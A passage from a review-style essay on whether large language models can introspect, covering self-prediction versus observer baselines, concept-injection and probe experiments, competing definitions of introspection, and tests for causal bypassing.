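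The positive values in the last two rows could come from the regression's assumption that the match rises with similarity in a straight line. A curve that flattened out near the top could produce the same values, so they don't show that models know themselves worse than they know others. A direct comparison among versions of the OLMo model avoids this assumption. In that comparison, being the same model changed the match by between −.011 and .008, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Typical matches were .14 to .40.

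These results weaken the case for privileged access in the test by Binder and colleagues, because each observer differed from its target in many ways besides being a separate model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* attributes to Song, Hu and Mahowald the view that predicting oneself well is a special case of predicting similar models well. But Binder and colleagues found the advantage of self-prediction in models trained to predict themselves, and nobody has shown that similarity explains all of it.

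The newer study also covers only knowledge of language. Only three of the eight wordings of its grammar question were about what the model itself would produce, and the main analysis averaged over all eight. "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" could reasonably be taken as a question about English rather than about the model. The researchers accept that larger, closed models might give a different result, but when they repeated the analysis with only their largest models, of 70 billion parameters or more, they again found no evidence of introspection.

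### Testing where models disagree

Researchers can also deal with resemblance between the target and the observer by using only questions on which the two behave differently. Ashuach and colleagues did this with the probes that predicted whether a model would answer correctly.

One study used probes to predict whether Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of seven to nine billion parameters would correctly answer three sets of factual questions and two of math problems. The probes read a model's activations while it processed a question, before it answered. On the full sets, probes reading the activations of the model being predicted generally did no better than the best probe reading another model's. But two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the math problems, so a probe could predict Llama's success from signs in Gemma's activations that Gemma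 was about to succeed.

The researchers then scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. For factual questions, the target's own activations were now more informative in all nine combinations of model and question set. For math, the target's activations had no advantage, and on one of the two sets the other models' activations were often better. The researchers suggest that whether a model recalls a fact depends on what that model has memorized, whereas the difficulty of a math problem is mostly visible in the problem itself. The factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which would fit gradual recall.

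The advantage was small. Accuracy here is how often a probe ranks a question the target gets right above one it gets wrong, so guessing would score .5. When the researchers added a 32-billion-parameter model as a possible observer, the target's lead was between .015 and .034 and statistically significant in seven of the nine combinations.

Selecting only questions where one model succeeds and the other fails also handicaps the observer. If Gemma's activations indicate that Gemma will succeed, a probe may predict that Llama will too, which is always wrong on these questions. Part of the target's lead may therefore come from the observer being misled. But the probe could be misled this way only if Gemma's activations contained information about Gemma's own success, so the result still suggests that models hold some information about their own success.

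The predictions came from probes, and the models were not asked any questions. The study therefore shows that the target's activations contain information that other models' activations lack, but not that the target can report it.

### When the observer is too similar

An observer that is too similar to the target may be able to predict it by introspecting on itself. Suppose someone asks a woman's identical twin whether the woman would enjoy a film. The twin imagines watching it and answers with her own reaction. If she predicts as accurately as the woman does, both may have used introspection, so the tie wouldn't show that the woman lacks privileged access.

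Using a near-copy of the target as the observer, such as the same model trained with a different random seed, can hide the target's privileged access. *Can LLMs Introspect?* counts self-simulation as privileged access because an outside observer can't recover the simulated answer from the prompt. But a near-copy often can, by simulating its own answer. The comparison would then show no advantage for the target, even though the target may have access that a less similar observer lacks.

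Seed variants also make an advantage hard to detect. In the grammar experiment, their direct preferences were so alike that a model was not significantly less similar to a seed variant than to itself. Answers that match one model's preferences will therefore match the other's almost equally well. The best reason to accept the negative result for grammar is that the match between a model's answers and its own preferences was never above .25. If the model and its seed variant had both reported their preferences accurately, their answers should have closely matched both sets of preferences.

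For temporary internal states, researchers can avoid the matching problem by using as the observer an exact copy of the target that lacks the state in question. This isn't possible with people. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open models as they worked and asked them whether anything had changed. The observer was an unaltered copy of the same model that saw only the visible text. It had the same knowledge and ability as the target, so if the target had done better, its advantage would have pointed to the altered activations.

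None of the models distinguished altered runs from ordinary ones better than chance, so the experiment never really tested the comparison with the observer. Ferrara had also planned to use a stronger model and a trained classifier as observers, and says that a positive result would have required them. A probe reading the activations of two of the models detected the change with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, so the information was there to report.

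This design doesn't work for lasting traits. If a model tends to give in when users object, its exact copy does too, and researchers can't remove the tendency from the copy without making it a different model.

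## What follows when the self-report wins, ties or loses?

Getting from a self-advantage to privileged access takes an argument with several premises:

- The target's answers match the criterion more closely than the observer's do.
- The observer had the same evidence, was as good at using it and had as much reason to be accurate.
- The observer resembles the target so closely that the target gains nothing just from resembling itself.
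- The criterion is independent of the self-report, and giving the report didn't change the behavior.
- So the target has a way of learning about itself that nobody else has.

An experiment measures only the difference in accuracy, and whether the other premises hold depends on how it is designed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) shows how hard it is to make them all hold at once. The researchers measured how much a model's explanation of its answer helped other models predict its behavior. They then replaced the explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. In every family, the models' own explanations helped more.

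But some of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their explanations may have drawn on this text, which the outside model couldn't read. An observer could use this text as evidence if someone supplied it, as with the silent remarks of Ryle's pupil. The Gemma 3 models don't reason this way and still had an advantage, so the hidden text can't be the full explanation. Every replacement model also came from a different family, so the similarity confound remains.

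The criterion can also favor the target unfairly, as when a student volunteers because she predicted that she would.

Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion is about all other observers, but the experiment tested only some of them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* makes this point about the models that reported the preferences of Macbeth and other characters. An observer confined to one conversation can't find out the weights behind those preferences, but one who can ask for many more choices can estimate them, as the researchers did. A win therefore shows privileged access only relative to the kind of observer tested, and only for the kind of question asked. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

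### Self-modeling and introspection

A target with privileged access may still be unaware of its internal states. Self-simulation gives a model something the observer lacks without requiring any such awareness. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic suggests calling this *self-modeling*, which means knowing facts such as how one would respond in a given situation. Lindsey would keep the word *introspection* for access to one's own internal states, and sets four conditions for it:

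- Accuracy: the report is correct.
- Grounding: the report depends on the state, so a different state would have produced a different report. A model trained to call itself a transformer can be right without inspecting anything.
- Internality: the state doesn't influence the report through text the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state before reporting it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and it completes the phrase "I am thinking about" with that word. It may have registered nothing.

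Beating an observer that reads the same text is evidence of accuracy and internality. It says little about grounding and nothing about metacognitive representation.

Lindsey tested these conditions by recording the activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and adding them to a model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1, now well behind the frontier, noticed and named the concept on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

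The model may have noticed only that something was unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* added trials in which nobody changed the activations but the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had done well on the original test, often reported these prompts as injections. They still couldn't tell the prompts from injections when the researchers added a manipulated prompt as a separate answer option.

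Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models often detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. A large Qwen model reported an injection on up to 54% of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept on at most 14%. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". The researchers compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a real signal comes with an invented explanation.

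They also asked the model whether *another* model had received an injection. At many layers, it answered yes about as often as it did for itself, so those answers weren't specifically about its own state. At some layers it answered yes more often for itself, which is better evidence. Even there, it could be led to make false claims. At one such setting, 29% of the time it reported feeling as though it had hands.

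### What a tie can hide

When self-reports and observer judgments are equally accurate, they may be based on the same information or on quite different information. The strength of the correlation between them helps show which.

Suppose each correlates .5 with the criterion. The square of a correlation is the share of the variance it explains, so either source alone explains 25%. Together they explain

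*R*² = (*r*ₛ² + *r*ₒ² − 2*r*ₛ*r*ₒ*a*) / (1 − *a*²)

where *r*ₛ and *r*ₒ are the correlations of the self-report and the observer with the criterion, and *a* is their correlation with each other. If *a* is .3, the result is

(.25 + .25 − .15) / (1 − .09) = .38

If *a* is .9, it is

(.25 + .25 − .45) / (1 − .81) = .26

When the self-report and the observer correlate at .9, the self-report adds about one percentage point to what the observer already explains. Both may be applying a shared causal theory, as the readers and observers in the job-applicant experiment seem to have done. When they correlate at .3, the self-report adds 13 points. Their errors are then almost unrelated, since two partly accurate sources with unrelated errors would still correlate at .25.

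The students who carried audio recorders tied with the people who knew them well, and the tie was useful because each set of ratings explained some of the variance that the other missed. Two models that each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly may be right on the same 70 or have as few as 40 in common. *Would this change your answer?* found a tie between models trained on their own behavior and models trained on each other's, but equal scores can't show whether they were right about the same claims.

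Researchers should therefore report incremental validity alongside the difference in accuracy. To measure it, they can predict the criterion from the observer's answers alone, then add the self-report and see how much the prediction improves on new questions.

An improvement still doesn't prove introspection, because the target may have had private evidence, or the self-report may help cancel out the observer's random errors. Two outside observers who each reached .5 and correlated .3 with each other would also explain 38% together, though neither could introspect on the target. A fair test therefore compares the improvement with that from adding a second trained observer as accurate as the self-report. If the self-report adds more than that observer does, random error is a less likely explanation, but private evidence and resemblance remain possible.

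### When the target loses

A target can lose to an observer because it has no access to the answer, or because something distorts the answer before the target reports it. For example, a student in love may privately doubt that the relationship will last but still tell a researcher that it will.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found signs of the correct answer inside a model that gave the wrong one. They injected a concept while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the first part of a conversation, stopped the injection, and then asked the model whether a concept had been injected. The probability of "yes" was 0.3%, against 0.2% without an injection. They also converted the activations at each layer into the words the model would have favored if it had stopped there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% a few layers before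 the end but dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

Adding a document that explained how a model might detect an injection raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. Some of this increase may not be specific to introspection, because injections also shifted answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. The document also lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, so adding it doesn't always help.

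*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) changed the model instead of the prompt. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and the researchers suspected that this training also teaches models to deny having internal states. They removed the activation pattern associated with refusal from a Gemma model. The model then detected 63.8% of injections, up from 10.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In another experiment, adding one fixed set of numbers to the model's activations raised detection by 75 percentage points for new concepts without increasing false alarms.

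A change that is identical on every trial can't provide information about which trials contain an injection. That information must already have been in the network, so the low detection rate was at least partly a failure to report it.

This gives some support to the idea that training on human preferences distorts self-reports, but the training seems to have made accurate reports possible as well as suppressing some of them. Before this training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. In another model, OLMo, the ability to tell the difference first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

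Researchers can separate distortion from lack of access by making the same change to every trial, such as using a different prompt or correcting for refusal, and checking whether the reports then distinguish the cases more accurately. A rise in "yes" answers isn't enough to show this, because false alarms may rise just as much. The pattern of errors also helps, because good correlational accuracy alongside poor level accuracy would be hard to explain unless the target had some source of information.

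Finding the answer with a probe is weaker evidence that the model has access to it. In Ferrara's experiment, probes detected altered activations that the models couldn't report. A network may contain information that no later step uses, much as a blood test can reveal something about a person that she can't feel.

### Does introspection require beating an observer?

Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 definition of awareness required people to be more accurate than an observer. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) count a model's self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. This definition, which they call *lightweight*, does not require the model to be more accurate than an observer.

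It still excludes many self-reports. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its process, it replied that it had read the poem aloud several times. They reject this as an imitation of how human writers talk.

Comșa and Shanahan do accept some reports of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, as introspection. They asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and correctly answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and correctly answered "high". The setting affected the sentence, which affected the report, so the setting and the report were causally linked. These were illustrations, and they didn't measure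 how often the model was right.

Song, Lederman, Hu and Mahowald argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly report that he has a fever, and his body caused the reading, but he hasn't introspected. They propose a *comparative* definition, under which introspection must give more reliable information about an internal state than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge.

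Two studies tested temperature reports in four models from OpenAI and Google. In one study, the reports followed how crazy or factual the sentence was, regardless of the actual temperature setting. Three of the four models also reported a "high" temperature more often after writing about unicorns or murlocs (video-game creatures) than after writing about elephants.

The other study compared each model's report about its own sentence with judgments from a separate run of the same model and from other models. The self-reports were no more accurate than the other models' judgments. But none of them did better than chance, so this tie doesn't show an observer matching a successful self-report. The comparison also put the self-reports at a disadvantage. About half of them came from models running at a high temperature, which also makes their reasoning more random, while the researchers ran all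 the outside judges at temperature zero.

The results are a problem for temperature reports even under the lightweight definition, because it requires accuracy. The researchers couldn't test the original Gemini models, which were no longer available.

One argument for the lightweight definition is that a stricter one would hold models to a standard that people may not meet. Many psychologists and philosophers doubt that people have direct, private access to their own minds, and if Ryle was roughly right, people learn about themselves much as they learn about others. It also seems odd for introspection to depend on how well an observer does. People would still feel hungry even if a scanner could detect their hunger better than they could. *Introspection in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the difficulty of telling direct self-knowledge from inference is a limit of our measurements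 and shouldn't decide what counts as introspection.

The case for the comparative definition is mainly practical. If another model could read the same sentence and judge the temperature equally well, the self-report would add nothing to that model's judgment. Introspection would be valuable because it could tell us things that are otherwise hard to find out. The condition about effort fits this purpose. An observer might estimate a model's preferences by collecting hundreds of choices and fitting weights to them, but a model that could report the same weights in a single answer would save that work.

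The comparative definition is hard to apply, however, because researchers can't test every possible process. A win stops counting once someone finds a simpler method that does as well. *Can LLMs Introspect?* found such a method for an experiment in which models learned to predict labels calculated from their own activations. A simple classifier given only the input words, before the network had processed them, was as accurate as the models.

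Aoki and colleagues tried to rule out such shortcuts by having models repeat a fixed sentence while trying to raise a score calculated from their activations. Neither the sentence nor the score revealed what the models had to change. Some models had statistically significant control over the score in some settings, but the effects were small and inconsistent.

The comparative definition is more useful for deciding whether to ask a model or an observer. But an observer's success doesn't show how the model produced its own answer, because two methods can be equally accurate even when only one depends on the model's internal state.

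### Tests that look for the mechanism

A report can be accurate without depending on the state it describes, because something else can produce both. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* calls this *causal bypassing* when an intervention makes a model's reports accurate by a route that doesn't go through the state. For instance, the same training data might teach a model to take risks and, separately, to describe itself as a risk-taker.

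Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, showed that this happens even with very accurate reports. They trained models to report how active a single neuron was at a particular word. On new text, the reports correlated highly with the true values. They then set the neuron to a random value while the model was running. For neurons in later layers, the reports mostly failed to follow the change, unless the word was near the end of the text. The models had apparently learned to estimate the activity from other signs, as someone might guess that a neuron for cities is active whenever the text mentions Paris. Including such random changes in the training made the reports follow the neuron and improved their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text.

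In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for a cause shared by a model's choices and its reports. They trained a Qwen model to choose on behalf of 100 characters with random preferences, but not to report those preferences. Partway through training, its choices correlated .82 with the intended preferences, while its reports correlated only about .25 with the weights it was using. Later, these correlations were .92 and .83.

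The researchers trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character, with one model starting from each stage. Both models in a pair chose well, but only the one from the later stage reported its preferences accurately. They then estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns had an average similarity of .34 in the accurate reporters and .08 in the inaccurate ones. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

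The researchers checked this by switching on only the parts of the model that mattered most for one task and testing it on the other. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

Comparing accuracy can't provide this kind of evidence, because it can't distinguish a report that comes from the cause of the choice from one that is right for an unrelated reason. Atkinson and colleagues call a model that gives the second kind of report a correct confabulator. Their method also doesn't require anyone to understand or check the report, so it might help where there is no criterion for judging accuracy. For now it works only for groups of models, because the scores of accurate and inaccurate models overlap, and they have tested it only on simple preferences that they created themselves.

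A shared cause doesn't settle whether a model is introspecting in Lindsey's sense. The same stored preference could produce both a choice and a statement about the preference, without the model monitoring how it chooses. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes a simpler case, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports would depend on the model's internal state and could be more accurate than any observer's based only on the text, but the rule need not represent the fact that the model is in that state. Better evidence of introspection would be an internal signal that responds to many kinds of disturbance and that the model also uses for other purposes, such as deciding when to hedge.

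*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) addresses the same problem by asking models where in the text an alteration occurred, or whether there was none. It gives indirect evidence against a simple link from the alteration to the answer. It also treats detecting an anomaly as a possible first stage of introspection, so finding that models detect only that something is unusual wouldn't by itself rule out introspection.
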